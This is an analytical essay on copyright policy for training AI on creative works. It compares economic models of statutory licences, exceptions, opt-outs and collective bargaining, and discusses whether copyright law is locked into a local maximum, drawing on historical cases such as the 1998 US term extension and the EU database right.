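Craft also matters to people who don't practise it. Illustrators often learn on routine jobs, the ones AI replaces first, so fewer may become good enough for difficult jobs. That would hurt future customers too, and they can't be surveyed now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the loss or gain of expertise among the effects their estimate leaves out.

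Cultural variety can matter even to people who don't buy the works. Someone in Cardiff who never reads Welsh novels may still be glad that people write them, and sales figures don't measure that. BRAID (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, warned that the government's proposed exception could harm "elements of our national identity and soft power". Biga, however, argues that a country with strict rules loses the chance to build models that understand its own language and culture.

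Lawmakers can allow for such effects without putting an exact price on them. In the example, free training had a net benefit of £12 million a year. That result would reverse if the 10,000 authors each lost satisfaction and standing worth more than £1,200 a year, or if each person in a country of 60 million valued the lost variety at more than 20 pence a year. Only harm that a rule on training would prevent counts towards either sum. Much of the damage to illustrators' craft would not count, because it would happen even if developers licensed every picture.

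## What economic models say about the best rule

To add up the gains and losses from a copyright rule, economists have to predict how people will react to it. No country has tried all four options, so they write equations for how creators, developers and users behave, and use the available data to compare the options.

### Paying for old works and for new ones

Economists separate the stock of existing works from the flow of future ones. Paying for the stock can't increase it, but expected pay can increase the flow. Suppose a fund pays £10 million for a million books published in past years. Each book earns £10, and the number of books stays the same. If the fund instead spends the money on the 10,000 books that authors publish next year, each earns £1,000, and an author who was thinking of giving up might finish one.

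In practice old and new works are harder to separate, because every new book soon becomes an old one. An author who sees developers train for free on last year's books may expect them to do the same with the next one. De Rassenfosse and colleagues mention a similar worry that suspending patents on Covid vaccines, though it would not have removed the existing vaccines, might have discouraged companies from developing vaccines for the next pandemic. Peukert adds that income from old works may fund new ones, as when a publisher uses sales of old titles to pay advances. Paying for old books then leads to new ones only if the people who receive the money spend it that way.

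### Peukert's ranking of the four options

The model that Peukert built for the European Parliament depends mainly on the flow of new works. It has four steps:

1. Works give AI its value. The most that any user would pay for AI is V = S × a^2.88 × √f. S is the stock of works, a is the share of it that developers may use, and f is freshness, the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone out of date. Freshness can't exceed 1.
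2. AI firms set a price. They pay a percentage of their sales as a royalty, and strong competition leads them to pass nearly all of it on to users.
3. The royalties go into a pool. A collecting organisation keeps a tenth for its costs and gives the rest to creators, which covers the cost of making more works.
4. Net social benefit is users' surplus plus AI firms' profits plus creators' royalties, minus the cost of the extra works and of running the system.

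Peukert assumes that creators make 21 per cent fewer works if nobody pays them for AI training, a figure taken from the fall in uploads at the photography site Unsplash. In this model, the best royalty is the smallest one that brings the flow of new works back to its old level. A lower royalty would leave AI outdated, while a higher one would make it more expensive without improving it.

The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year, based on American data. The last row shows the royalty that creators would choose if they could set it alone.

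| Option | Total | Users | AI firms | Creators, after the cost of extra works | Running the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | −0.2 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | −3.8 |
| Exception | 79.8 | 79.8, shared with AI firms | Shared with users | 0 | 0 |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | 73.9, shared with AI firms | Shared with users | 0 | 0 |
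| Royalty that pays creators most | 63.6 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 |

Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it on making the missing works, which leaves them $3 million. Peukert regards this as full compensation, since the royalty is just enough to restore their reason to work. The model excludes their ordinary income from selling books or pictures. Under the licensing market, creators keep $32 billion after costs, but users are almost $42 billion worse off than under the statutory licence.

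Peukert appears to subtract the running costs twice, because the creators' $32.2 billion is already what remains after those costs. Counting them once would raise the figure for the licensing market to about $88 billion and for the statutory licence to about $99 billion, but the options would stay in the same order.

### What drives the ranking

The statutory licence beats the exception by $19 billion because it prevents a 21 per cent fall in new works. When AI becomes less valuable, fewer people use it and each gains less, so total surplus falls with the square of V. The formula takes the square root of freshness, which cancels the square, so 21 per cent fewer new works means 21 per cent less surplus. On a base of about $100 billion, that is a loss of roughly $21 billion, which the licence prevents for less than $3 billion.

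The square root is a modelling choice, and Peukert says the right power is hard to measure and probably differs between fields. In one experiment, personalised news recommendations no longer brought extra clicks after a day and a half without fresh data about the reader, whereas language models trained on text up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025. If freshness had a power of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the fall in new works would cost about $2.4 billion a year, roughly the same as the cost of preventing it, and the exception would do as well as the licence.

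The cost of the missing works is equally uncertain. Peukert uses $1.64 per song, an inflation-adjusted figure from an earlier study, though hardly anyone could write and record a song for that. By the model's formulas, bringing back all the missing works is worthwhile if it costs less than about $18 billion a year, eight times the $2.2 billion that creators spend on them under the statutory licence. The 21 per cent comes from photographers who were giving their pictures away, and it doesn't show how many would return for a royalty.

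The opt-out ranks last among the realistic options because of the exponent of 2.88 in the formula. Peukert uses a finding that about 2 per cent of rights holders had removed their works from the LAION image collection. The formula assumes that losing 2 per cent of the works lowers V by nearly 6 per cent, because the withdrawn works differ from the rest and leave gaps. But Fan and colleagues' small model did no worse on general knowledge when opt-outs removed a larger share of its text. There is little evidence that opt-outs do as much damage as the formula assumes, though larger models may lose more.

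The weak result for the licensing market comes from Peukert's assumption that copyright owners have a lot of bargaining power. If AI firms keep $1.3 billion while creators and their collecting organisation receive $38 billion, royalties are about 97 per cent of sales. The formulas then imply a price of more than $100 a month, compared with about $5 when training is free. Real licensing deals totalled only about $300 million by September 2025. If owners have much less bargaining power than Peukert assumes, users would lose far less than $42 billion and creators would gain far less than $32 billion.

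The ranking also depends on counting a dollar the same whoever receives it. If a dollar for a creator counted one and a half times as much as a dollar for a user, the licensing market would rank above the statutory licence with the same figures.

Peukert calls the best royalty modest, but the payments in the table imply that it is about half of AI firms' sales. It would roughly double the price, from about $5 to $10 a month. In the model, only about 1 per cent of users would leave, because users value AI at far more than they pay. The royalty rate is high partly because the estimate of AI firms' American sales, $2.25 billion a year, is small and out of date. Anthropic alone now takes in several times as much worldwide in a quarter. With larger sales, a much lower rate would raise the same sum.

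A royalty close to zero can be the best choice in three situations. If the collecting organisation keeps much of the money, little reaches creators. If a few AI firms dominate the market, prices are already too high and a royalty does more damage. And if royalties strongly discouraged developers from improving their models, an effect the main calculation ignores, an exception could be better.

Setting the royalty too high does less harm than setting it too low. By the model's formulas, a royalty of 60 per cent would cost society roughly $0.1 billion a year compared with the best rate, while one of 40 per cent would cost nearly $8 billion, because AI would start to go stale. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err on the high side. This advice depends on the assumption about freshness, since with a power of 0.05 a low royalty would do little harm.

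Peukert says the numbers are "not policy advice" and only illustrate how the model works, and has published an online version where anyone can change the inputs. The report still recommends statutory licensing as the default. The model supports that recommendation to the extent that AI needs a steady flow of new works and creators respond to pay.

### Free use while data last

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, ask how the best fee for training AI on a work changes as developers run out of material. Their model has two periods. In each, people of differing skill choose whether to make a work by hand, make it with AI, or make nothing. A regulator sets the fee that a developer owes for each work it trains on. A fee of zero is a copyright exception, and a positive fee works like a statutory licence. The regulator also decides how much copyright protection works made with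 AI receive.

One of their numerical examples, scaled up and expressed here in pounds, shows what happens when AI improves. A good work earns its maker £60 if made by hand and £36 if made with AI, because AI-made works have weaker protection. Making a work costs £30 by hand and £5 with AI. A person's skill is the chance that their handmade work is good. If they use AI, that chance depends 60 per cent on the quality of the model and 40 per cent on their skill.

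In Yang and Zhang's model, the more skilled half of people make works before AI arrives. If the AI's quality is 40 per cent, only the top 26 per cent of people still work by hand. At 80 per cent, only the top 7 per cent do, and with a perfect AI nobody does. But Yang and Zhang assume that only good handmade works can improve the AI, so each improvement reduces the supply of material for the next.

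A fee can slow this. If the developer pays £20 for each good handmade work and buys them all, the top 36 per cent work by hand when the model's quality is 80 per cent, instead of the top 7 per cent. Whether the fee is worth having depends on how much unused material the developer already has:

- If old material is plentiful, free use is best. A fee makes training more expensive, and almost none of the money reaches people making new works, because new works are a tiny part of what the developer buys. Free use gives the best model, the highest income for creators in the second period, and the greatest net social benefit.
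- If old material has run out, free use can leave the developer with nothing new to train on. A very high fee fails too, because the developer stops buying and the fee no longer encourages anyone to make works. In the numerical examples, a moderate fee does best.

Yang and Zhang suggest that video generators still have plenty of training material, while language models are closer to running short. The best fee for using that material could therefore be zero for video generators and positive for language models, and could rise over time. When material is scarce, a policymaker who cared only about AI progress would choose a higher fee than one who cared only about consumers.

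The fee's effect also depends on how strongly the law protects AI-made works. American authorities have refused copyright for works that a machine made without enough human input, while a Beijing court granted it in 2023 for an image made with prompts. Stronger protection leads more people to use AI instead of making the handmade works that developers need. Yang and Zhang therefore find that when material is scarce, free use does well if protection for AI-made works is weak and badly if it is strong.

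Developers may be further from running out of training data than the model implies, since they increasingly train on synthetic text. Yang and Zhang say their conclusions hold as long as human works are more useful for training, but the case for a fee weakens as synthetic text becomes more useful. Their model also leaves out competition between works, so a good novel earns the same amount no matter how many AI-written novels are published, and the dilution that worried Judge Chhabria can't happen. If dilution does happen in reality, people will make fewer handmade works than the model predicts.

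### Works whose owners can negotiate

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes small AI models from large ones by whether their developers can identify and negotiate with the owners of the works they need. A small model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series, depends on a known set of scripts. The developer of a large model, such as a general chatbot trained on much of the web, can't negotiate with every owner.

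With a small AI model, the creator first decides how much to invest in a work, then negotiates with the developer. They will agree to use the work for training whenever that increases their joint profit, with or without copyright, so copyright only changes the payment. Without it, a creator who fears losing sales may even have to pay the developer not to use the work. A creator who expects a better deal because of copyright invests more beforehand, and a better work is also worth more for training. Copyright therefore increases net social benefit.

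Suppose that users of an AI tool have a one-in-five chance of getting a creator's work from it without paying, and that the work's value for training is 0.5. Gans measures this value by how much the work lowers the cost of a good model. The creator then chooses a quality of 0.20 without copyright and 0.35 with it. Both are below the best quality for society, 0.625, because even with copyright the creator collects only part of what the work is worth to others.

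With a large AI model, negotiation is impossible and nobody knows in advance which works will lose sales. If copyright forbids training without permission, the developer leaves the works out and the AI is worse. If copyright allows it, creators invest less. In the version of the economic model with specific formulas, allowing it is better when the value of the works for training is greater than L² / (2(1 − L)), where L is the average chance of getting a work from the AI without buying it. The training value has to exceed only 0.025 if L is 20 per cent, but 1.6 if L is 80 per cent. So the case for letting general chatbots train without permission is strong as long as they seldom replace the works they learned from.

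Gans then proposes a rule that avoids this choice. Developers may train on everything, and an owner whose losses turn out to exceed a threshold can claim the lost profits afterwards. Creators therefore know that they will be compensated for serious losses. A lower threshold gives a better result, as long as the developer can afford the claims.

The proposal works in theory because everyone can see each owner's loss once the AI is on sale. In practice, losses are hard to trace, as the lawsuit against Meta showed. The calculation also covers only people who get the creator's own content through the AI. A flood of works that copy nothing from the creator would need a separate rule.

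### Many creators and one buyer

Dai and colleagues argue that creators would do too little original work even if every owner had firm rights and negotiation cost nothing, because so few AI firms buy training data.

Suppose that each unit of work by an original writer adds £100 to the value of an AI system. The writer's first unit costs £1 of effort, the second £2, and so on, so the best outcome for society is 100 units. The AI firm has to pay the same price for every unit, so buying more means paying more for all of them. The firm's profit is highest, at £2,500, when it pays £50 per unit and the writer supplies 50 units. At £100 per unit, the writer would supply 100 units but the firm would make no profit. Society's gain is therefore £3,750 instead of about £5,000.

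The firm cuts output less when writers produce similar work. If many reporters cover the same event, the early reports are worth a lot and the later ones little. The socially best amount of work from each reporter is therefore small, and the firm would lose too much by cutting it further. In the extreme case of a very large number of similar creators, Dai and colleagues find that each does about 79 per cent of the socially best amount, while a fully original creator does about half. This doesn't necessarily mean that original creators receive a lower price.

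Over time the problem can get worse. As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, and their works become more alike and less useful for training. The firm then lowers the price it pays, and original creators leave for other jobs. Without them, the AI's quality reaches a limit, and training on more of these similar works cannot raise it. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". The result depends on the firm paying one price for all works and seeking only immediate profit. They acknowledge that a firm able to recognise original work could pay more for it and keep those creators.

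They propose an organisation that bargains for all creators together. It would resemble ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs for public performance. Those societies mainly save the cost of negotiating thousands of separate licences, while this one would mainly counter the buyer's market power and pay more to original creators. The AI firm would pay a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with creators' work, and the organisation would divide the money according to how much each creator added to the total gain. In the example, the writer would supply 100 units, and the fixed sum would determine each side's share of the £5,000.

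The organisation would need to know how much each creator contributes, and would have to act in creators' interests. Dai and colleagues assume both, and say the proposal is a benchmark and not a finished policy. The second assumption seems optimistic given how existing organisations behave. Peukert cites research showing that publishers and other intermediaries keep much of the income from copyright and that, apart from a few stars, artists get little through collecting societies. The result that free use leaves creators with no reason to work is also too strong, because the model's creators earn money only from the AI firm, while real authors also sell books.

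*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes treating an AI output as infringing if the system could not have produced it without a particular work. In their model, if most new works resemble earlier ones, almost no output depends on any single work once the training collection is large enough, so the rule restricts almost nothing. If some works are very different from everything before them, the rule can keep protecting their creators however large the collection grows. Liang and Lu don't calculate the effect on welfare, but their result suggests that a payment based on each work's individual contribution would go mainly to unusual works, and that most creators could be paid only as a group.

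### Higher pay and fewer sales

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that when a platform sells human-made works alongside its own AI, as some stock-photo sites do, paying creators can make it harder for them to keep working as they do now. Most of the argument for paying creators rests on the assumption that payment makes this easier.

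Two creators, one better than the other, sell on the platform, and each customer has slightly different tastes. The AI learns from both creators and can match any customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for human works and another for AI works. If a creator leaves, the platform loses her works and can no longer train on them.

Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays only if she sells enough to cover her costs. The platform wants her works for its AI, so it keeps human works cheap enough for her to find buyers. Once the platform has to share its AI revenue with the creators, her share alone covers her costs, so the platform raises the price of human works and moves her customers to the AI.

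An example that meets the model's conditions has 1,000 customers. A perfectly matched picture is worth 50p from the weaker creator, 70p from the stronger one and 65p from the AI. Creators receive 30 per cent of the sales of their own works, and in the paid case they also split 30 per cent of AI sales equally.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human work | 40p | 67.5p |
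| Price of an AI work | 65p | 65p |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 100 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 300 | 25 |
| Customers of the AI | 600 | 975 |
| Weaker creator's income | £12 | £95 |
| Stronger creator's income | £36 | £100 |
| Platform's profit | £502 | £455 |
| Customers' surplus | £50 | Less than £1 |
| Total | £600 | £651 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same with or without payment, so the creators lose customers only because the platform now charges more for their works. Total surplus rises because more customers get a picture that suits them exactly. Customers don't benefit, since the platform charges them everything the AI picture is worth to them. As the AI improves, payment lets the platform move still more customers to it, until nobody buys from either creator, whereas without payment the creators' sales don't change.

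This is a good outcome for a creator who cares only about income, but one who also wants buyers for her pictures, and the skill and standing that come with commissions, may prefer the £12. Luo and colleagues leave out these losses and any effect on how many new works creators make. The result also depends on one platform controlling both prices. A developer that trains on books from the open web doesn't set the price of those books, so it can't push readers towards its chatbot in this way. The model is therefore a much better fit for the stock-photo marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied than for the lawsuits by novelists and newspapers.

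### Where the models agree

| Model | What it assumes | What it concludes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert | AI loses value without new works, and royalties restore them cheaply | A statutory licence is best, and an exception with opt-out is the worst realistic option | Developers' choices about improving models; creators' other income |
| Yang and Zhang | Only human works improve models, and people choose whether to use AI | Free use is best while unused data last; a moderate fee is best when they run out | Human and AI works competing for the same buyers |
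| Gans | Creators invest before any deal, and owners can negotiate only over small models | Copyright is better for small models; for large ones, free training with compensation for proven harm can beat both simple rules | The difficulty of proving harm; competition from works that copy nothing |
| Dai and colleagues | One AI firm buys all the data, and many creators' works are alike | Free use and individual rights both fail; collective bargaining can fix this | Creators' income from readers; the organisation's own interests and lack of information |
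| Luo and colleagues | One platform sells both human and AI works and sets both prices | Payment raises creators' income and total surplus, but lowers their sales and customers' surplus | Effects on new works; losses that money doesn't measure |

None of the models supports requiring individual permission for every work in a very large collection. In Peukert's model, owners charge too much. In Gans's, the negotiations never take place, and in Dai and colleagues', the buyer pays too little. The price depends on who has more bargaining power, so they can't all be right about it. All three prefer a rule that lets developers use nearly everything while creators still get paid, through a statutory licence, compensation afterwards or a collective deal. Yang and Zhang reach a similar position once old material has run out. Like Peukert, they find that a fee can be too high as well as too low.

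The models agree partly because all of them, except that of Luo and colleagues, assume that creators make more or better works when they expect more money. Italian composers did so after copyright was introduced, but musicians did not make less music when file sharing cut their income. If creators of the works that AI needs respond only weakly to pay, royalties mostly move money from users to creators, and society loses the cost of collecting them. Free training would then produce a greater net social benefit than any of these payment schemes, though creators would still be poorer.

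## Whether copyright law is stuck at a local maximum

The economic models compare whole systems, such as a statutory licence and a free exception, but lawmakers usually change one part of the existing law at a time. Several sensible changes in a row can leave them with a worse system than one they never considered.

A local maximum is a point higher than everything near it, though there may be higher points farther away. A walker in thick fog who only goes uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Copyright law is at a local maximum if every small change to it would do harm but some larger reform would do good.

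People who call copyright law stuck often confuse the claim that it is at a local maximum with two others. One is that the law is outdated, meaning that it serves society less well than it did before AI. The other is that the difficulty of changing the law keeps it in place, which economists call lock-in. Each claim can be true without the others. A law may serve people less well than it used to and still be the best available. A much better law may be easy to adopt, but nobody has considered a change that large. And a good law can be as hard to change as a bad one.

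*Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, an essay by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the law is outdated. Courts are used to comparing one work with one copy, while a single training collection can hold billions of images. Crawford and Schultz want a more radical reassessment and see a possible model in the collective bargaining agreements won by film writers, actors and directors, many of whom own no copyright. A commentary from the Brookings think tank goes further, saying that copyright law evolved to a balanced outcome after earlier technologies but cannot do so this time. *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (González Salmerón, 2025) reports that other experts think judges can adapt the old rules by interpretation. Evidence that AI strains the old rules doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows neither that a better arrangement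 exists nor that anything stops lawmakers from adopting it.

### Four rules in a row

Suppose a country has four possible copyright rules, and a small reform can only move it from one rule to the next. Under rule A, developers need permission for every copy. Rule B adds an exception that owners can opt out of. Rule C replaces the exception with an organisation that licenses works in bulk, but only some owners have joined, so developers pay its fees and still have to negotiate with everyone else. Under rule D, the organisation covers almost every owner. The payoffs are invented and stand for net social benefit.

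| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | 62 | 58 | 85 |
| After AI | 55 | 62 | 58 | 85 |

Before AI, a reformer who takes one step at a time, and only if it improves the law, stays at A. AI then lowers the value of A to 55. The reformer moves to B, which is worth 7 more, and stops there because C would be worth 4 less than B. The country has quickly updated its outdated law, but it has only moved from one local maximum to another and is still 23 short of D.

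The dip at C exists because some parts of a system are useful only together. An organisation that licenses half the works has most of the costs of one that licenses them all, but it saves developers little negotiation.

The example so far leaves out the losses that come with change. Suppose the need for new contracts and systems takes away 3 points in a move from A to B, and 20 in a jump straight to D. Before AI, the jump would have left the country with 65, so staying at A was right even for someone who knew about D. After AI, the jump still gives 65, which is now more than the 59 from moving to B or the 55 from staying at A.

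If the country moves to B first, a later jump to D still gives 65 from then on, slightly more than the 62 it gets by staying at B. But by then firms and owners will have built their businesses around B. If that raises the jump's cost from 20 to 25, the jump gives only 60, and the country is better off staying at B. The step to B was an improvement, but it made the jump to D no longer worthwhile. The step would still have been right if D had been many years away, because the country would otherwise have had to stay at A in the meantime.

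### Keyboards, taxis and copyright

The best-known account of lock-in is about the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance ones, can strongly influence where it ends. In the 1870s the makers of an early typewriter arranged its letters to stop the metal arms from jamming. Later designs removed that problem, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the keyboard that employers owned. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a mathematical model to show that if technologies improve as more people adopt them,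 chance events can lock an economy into an inefficient technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not undo this.

Copyright has some of the same features. Publishing contracts, collecting societies and court precedents all rely on shared definitions of a copy and an author, so changing one definition affects all of them. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for changing a legal approach depends heavily on how many parts of the law rely on it. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that past experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. For example, a magazine and a photographer can agree on a fee in two emails because both know roughly what a licence covers. Even a better definition would disrupt that shared understanding for a while.

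Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, accept that history matters but doubt that it often traps people. They count a bad outcome as a failure only if somebody could have recognised and reached a better one at a reasonable cost. The typewriter story is weak by that test. The main evidence for a faster keyboard was a US Navy study supervised by the keyboard's designer, August Dvorak, and other studies found little or no advantage. Markets also escape early choices. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year lead over VHS, but buyers moved to VHS because its tapes could hold a whole film.

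Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about law, because someone who designs a better video recorder can get rich by selling it, but nobody can profit in quite the same way from a better statute. Still, they cite research finding that the first version of a provision in American states' limited liability company laws did not usually become the standard.

Gordon Tullock, an American economist, explained why bad rules can survive even when nobody seems to profit from them. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he argued that the first holders of a privilege make a large gain, but later holders pay for that gain in the price. Taxi licences were one of his examples. If a city limits the number of taxis and each licence brings in an extra £5,000 a year, a licence sells for £100,000 at 5 per cent interest. The buyer earns only a normal return on that money but would lose all of it if the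 city abolished the limit. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock*, Adam Smith had seen the same difficulty with tariffs, which he feared the "clamorous importunity of partial interests" would keep in place.

The same thing happens when investors buy old songs or books. The copyright in a book that earns £1,000 a year and has 40 years of protection left is worth about £17,200 at 5 per cent interest. If Parliament cut the remaining protection to ten years and the income then stopped, it would be worth about £7,700. The author's grandchildren would keep the money from selling it, and the buyer would lose about £9,500. Much of that loss would be a transfer to readers, so it would count for little in a calculation of net benefit, but it would give the buyer a strong reason to lobby against the cut. A cut that applied only to future books would avoid the problem,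 though readers would wait decades for the benefit.

### The American term extension of 1998

In 1998 the United States added twenty years to copyright, as lobbyists had wanted. Tech Insider's *Court Upholds Copyright Extension* lists Disney, AOL Time Warner and the heirs of Dr. Seuss among the law's strong supporters. Applegate's *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, an article on the case that followed, notes that without the extension, copyright in the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoons would have begun to expire at the end of 2003. Opponents argued in *Brief Amici Curiae* (2002) that the lobbying mainly aimed to extend protection for existing works.

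Akerlof, Arrow and fifteen other economists who opposed the law in the Supreme Court also considered whether authors might write more in the hope of further extensions. In *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (2002), they calculated that at 7 per cent interest even a perpetual copyright would be worth only 0.12 per cent more to an author than the new term. They thought the law's costs were larger than its benefits, partly because people who build on old works would have to find the owners and pay them for another twenty years.

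In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, the Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Ginsburg (2003), writing for the majority, pointed to the extensions of 1831, 1909 and 1976, which had also covered existing works. Past extensions therefore helped to justify this one. In dissent, Breyer (2003) called the new term "virtually perpetual".

Congress hasn't extended the term since, so books from 1923 came out of copyright in 2019 and the first Mickey Mouse cartoons in 2024. It hasn't shortened the term either, which Tullock's theory helps to explain. The case is good evidence that owners can push a rule well past the point where it encourages new work, but weaker evidence that a much shorter term would be better, because Liebowitz's sales figures suggest that old books may reach more readers when someone owns the copyright.

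### Treaty minimums

Until 1978, US copyright lasted 28 years unless the owner renewed it. A study that Akerlof and colleagues cite found that fewer than 15 per cent did, although renewal cost only a few dollars. Congress dropped the requirement for works made from 1978 onwards, and the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989. If Liebowitz is right that renewable copyright may be the best system, the United States once had something like it.

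Returning to shorter terms and required renewal would now be difficult. The Berne Convention requires members to protect most works for at least the author's life plus 50 years, and forbids them to make foreign authors register or renew. Members can revise these provisions only if nobody votes against the change. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), repeats most of these rules and allows trade complaints against countries that break them. A country that left the Berne Convention would therefore still owe foreigners most of the same protection. A country could require renewal from its own authors only, but it would then be treating them worse than foreigners. A 15-year term like the one Pollock calculated would breach the treaties if it applied to foreign works.

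Large countries can sometimes ignore the treaties. In 2000 a WTO panel found that an American exemption, which lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying, failed the three-step test. The United States paid about $3.3 million in compensation for a few years and kept the exemption. A small country that depends on exports would take a greater risk by doing the same.

Treaties largely explain why copyright terms remain long, but they allow much more variation in rules on AI training, so they are a weak reason not to change those rules. Japan and the EU countries all belong to the Berne Convention, yet Japan's exceptions differ from the EU's. Some lawyers argue that an opt-out is a formality of the kind Berne prohibits, because owners who do nothing lose control of the use. A statutory licence for training would also have to pass the three-step test, but paying owners should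 make it easier to show that the licence does not unreasonably prejudice them.

### A European right that nobody could show was useful

Since 1996 the EU has given database makers a right, separate from copyright, to stop others from extracting a substantial part of a database. It lasts 15 years and covers databases that took a lot of money or effort to make, even if nothing about them is creative. Legislators hoped the right would help European producers catch up with American ones, who have no such right.

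The European Commission found in 2005 that the EU's database right had no proven effect on the production of databases. Europe's share of the databases in a leading directory had fallen from 33 to 24 per cent between 2002 and 2004, while the American share had risen from 62 to 72 per cent. Publishers told the Commission that the right was crucial, according to Agence Europe's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reported that the options included amending the right and leaving it alone. The Commission invited comments until March 2006, and the right remained in force.

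The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) again found no proven effect on production. Most of the database owners in its survey said the law hadn't influenced their decisions to invest. The Commission nevertheless concluded that a limited reform would be "largely disproportionate", and that any worthwhile change would "need to be substantial" and require a stronger case. This conclusion, from the body in charge of the rule, comes close to describing a local maximum.

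But the evaluation found little harm either. In 2004 the EU's highest court had ruled that the right did not cover data that a business creates in its main activity, such as a racing authority's list of runners. Most companies therefore could not use the right to lock up information. Contracts and prices mattered more to users than the right did. A rule that does little good and little harm can last for decades without the law being stuck, and repealing this one might not have been worth the effort. The EU's Data Act of 2023 did narrow the right slightly by excluding data generated by connected devices.

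### Piano rolls and Japan's exception

Lawmakers sometimes make larger changes. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll, the punched paper that operates a player piano, was not a copy of the sheet music, so manufacturers owed composers nothing. Congress could have responded by giving composers full control over recordings, but that might have given much of the market to the Aeolian Company, a large roll maker that had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers in case the law changed.

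The Copyright Act of 1909 avoided both free copying and a monopoly. A composer could decide whether anyone recorded a song, but once somebody had, anyone else could record it too for two cents a copy. The right covered only music published after the Act took effect, so manufacturers owed nothing for older songs. Congress was rewriting all of copyright law at the time, so it could trade one change against another. The composers got paid even though they had just lost in court, which suggests that a clear win for one side doesn't always rule out a later compromise.

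The new licence then became locked in too. Congress had written the rate into the statute and found it hard to change, so it stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time prices in general had risen about sixfold. The licence did let singers record one another's songs without asking, which people still value.

Japan passed an exception for computer analysis in 2009 and replaced it in 2018 with its present, broader rule. Few copyright owners then earned money from licensing works for analysis, and chatbots that write novels did not exist, so owners had little privilege to defend and Tullock's trap barely applied. But because they acted early, legislators couldn't take account of what generative AI would do, and officials have since had to narrow the rule through guidance.

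Large changes to copyright law are therefore possible. But both reforms either protected existing businesses or barely affected them, whereas a shorter copyright term for existing works would take away years of protection that people have paid for.

### How rules on AI could lock in

Old rules that require permission for AI training can weaken the demand for their own reform. If developers train abroad, as they do in the British case, fewer are left to press for change, and users who can get foreign chatbots hardly notice the restriction. But strict rules may also provoke a backlash. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, told the U.S. Copyright Office that using copyright to stop AI early could lead legislators to weaken copyright in ways that harm creators more than AI does.

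A broad exception for AI training has the opposite danger. Owners can charge for training only if somebody keeps registers of works, collects consents and settles on prices, and nobody has much reason to build such a system if training is free. A legislature that wanted to restore payment ten years later would have no licensing organisation or price records to work with. It would also face several very large companies whose shareholders, like Tullock's taxi owners, had bought in at prices that assumed the rule would last and would lose money if it changed.

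Private licensing deals can also become entrenched, even if lawmakers do nothing. Once a few large companies have licensed the best archives, they have a reason to oppose a statutory licence that would open the same archives to rivals, and publishers with good contracts may join them. The four American companies that were the buyers in all the major British content deals in 2024 are well placed to do this. Congress faced a similar prospect with Aeolian and acted before Aeolian's exclusive contracts could take effect.

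Oscar Guinea, in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, fears that compulsory licensing would have the same result. He argues that the largest American firms could pay the fees and the lawyers, but a European start-up that adapts a model to save airlines fuel could not. His objection fits private negotiation better than a statutory licence, which replaces bargaining with a published rate. Whether that rate would burden the start-up depends largely on whether it applies to companies that only adapt someone else's model.

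Lobbying on AI may push the law towards an easy intermediate step. According to Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright*, attempts to limit copyright used to fail because no group with enough political power supported them, and AI companies have changed that. But these companies want freedom to train, and they have little reason to spend money lobbying for shorter terms or for easier use of books whose owners nobody can find. An exemption for training would satisfy them and remove the strongest new supporters of wider reform, much as moving to B in the example makes the jump to D less likely.

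No single rule has yet become entrenched worldwide. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules on scraping training data differ from country to country, and American courts have not settled the matter. Developers and copyright owners still have reason to doubt that current arrangements will last, so neither group has fully built its business on them.

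### Whether anyone can see the better rule

In the example, everyone knows that D is worth 85, but real reformers have only proposals of unknown value. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) proposes removing copyright obstacles to training while making sure that authors are paid. ICLE suggests that an entirely different form of property right might help owners and developers strike deals, but doesn't claim to have found one. The economic models favour different payment schemes depending on assumptions that nobody has tested.

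Liebowitz and Margolis made this objection to the economists in the *Eldred* case. They wrote that to judge a copyright extension, economists would need to know how many extra works it produces, what those works are worth and how much use of existing works it prevents, and that economists know none of these. They also quoted Harold Demsetz's point that imagining an improvement is different from being able to make it. Anyone who calls the present law a local maximum has to show that the alternative would work with real collecting societies, which may keep much of the money, and real legislators, who may set the price in the statute and never update it.

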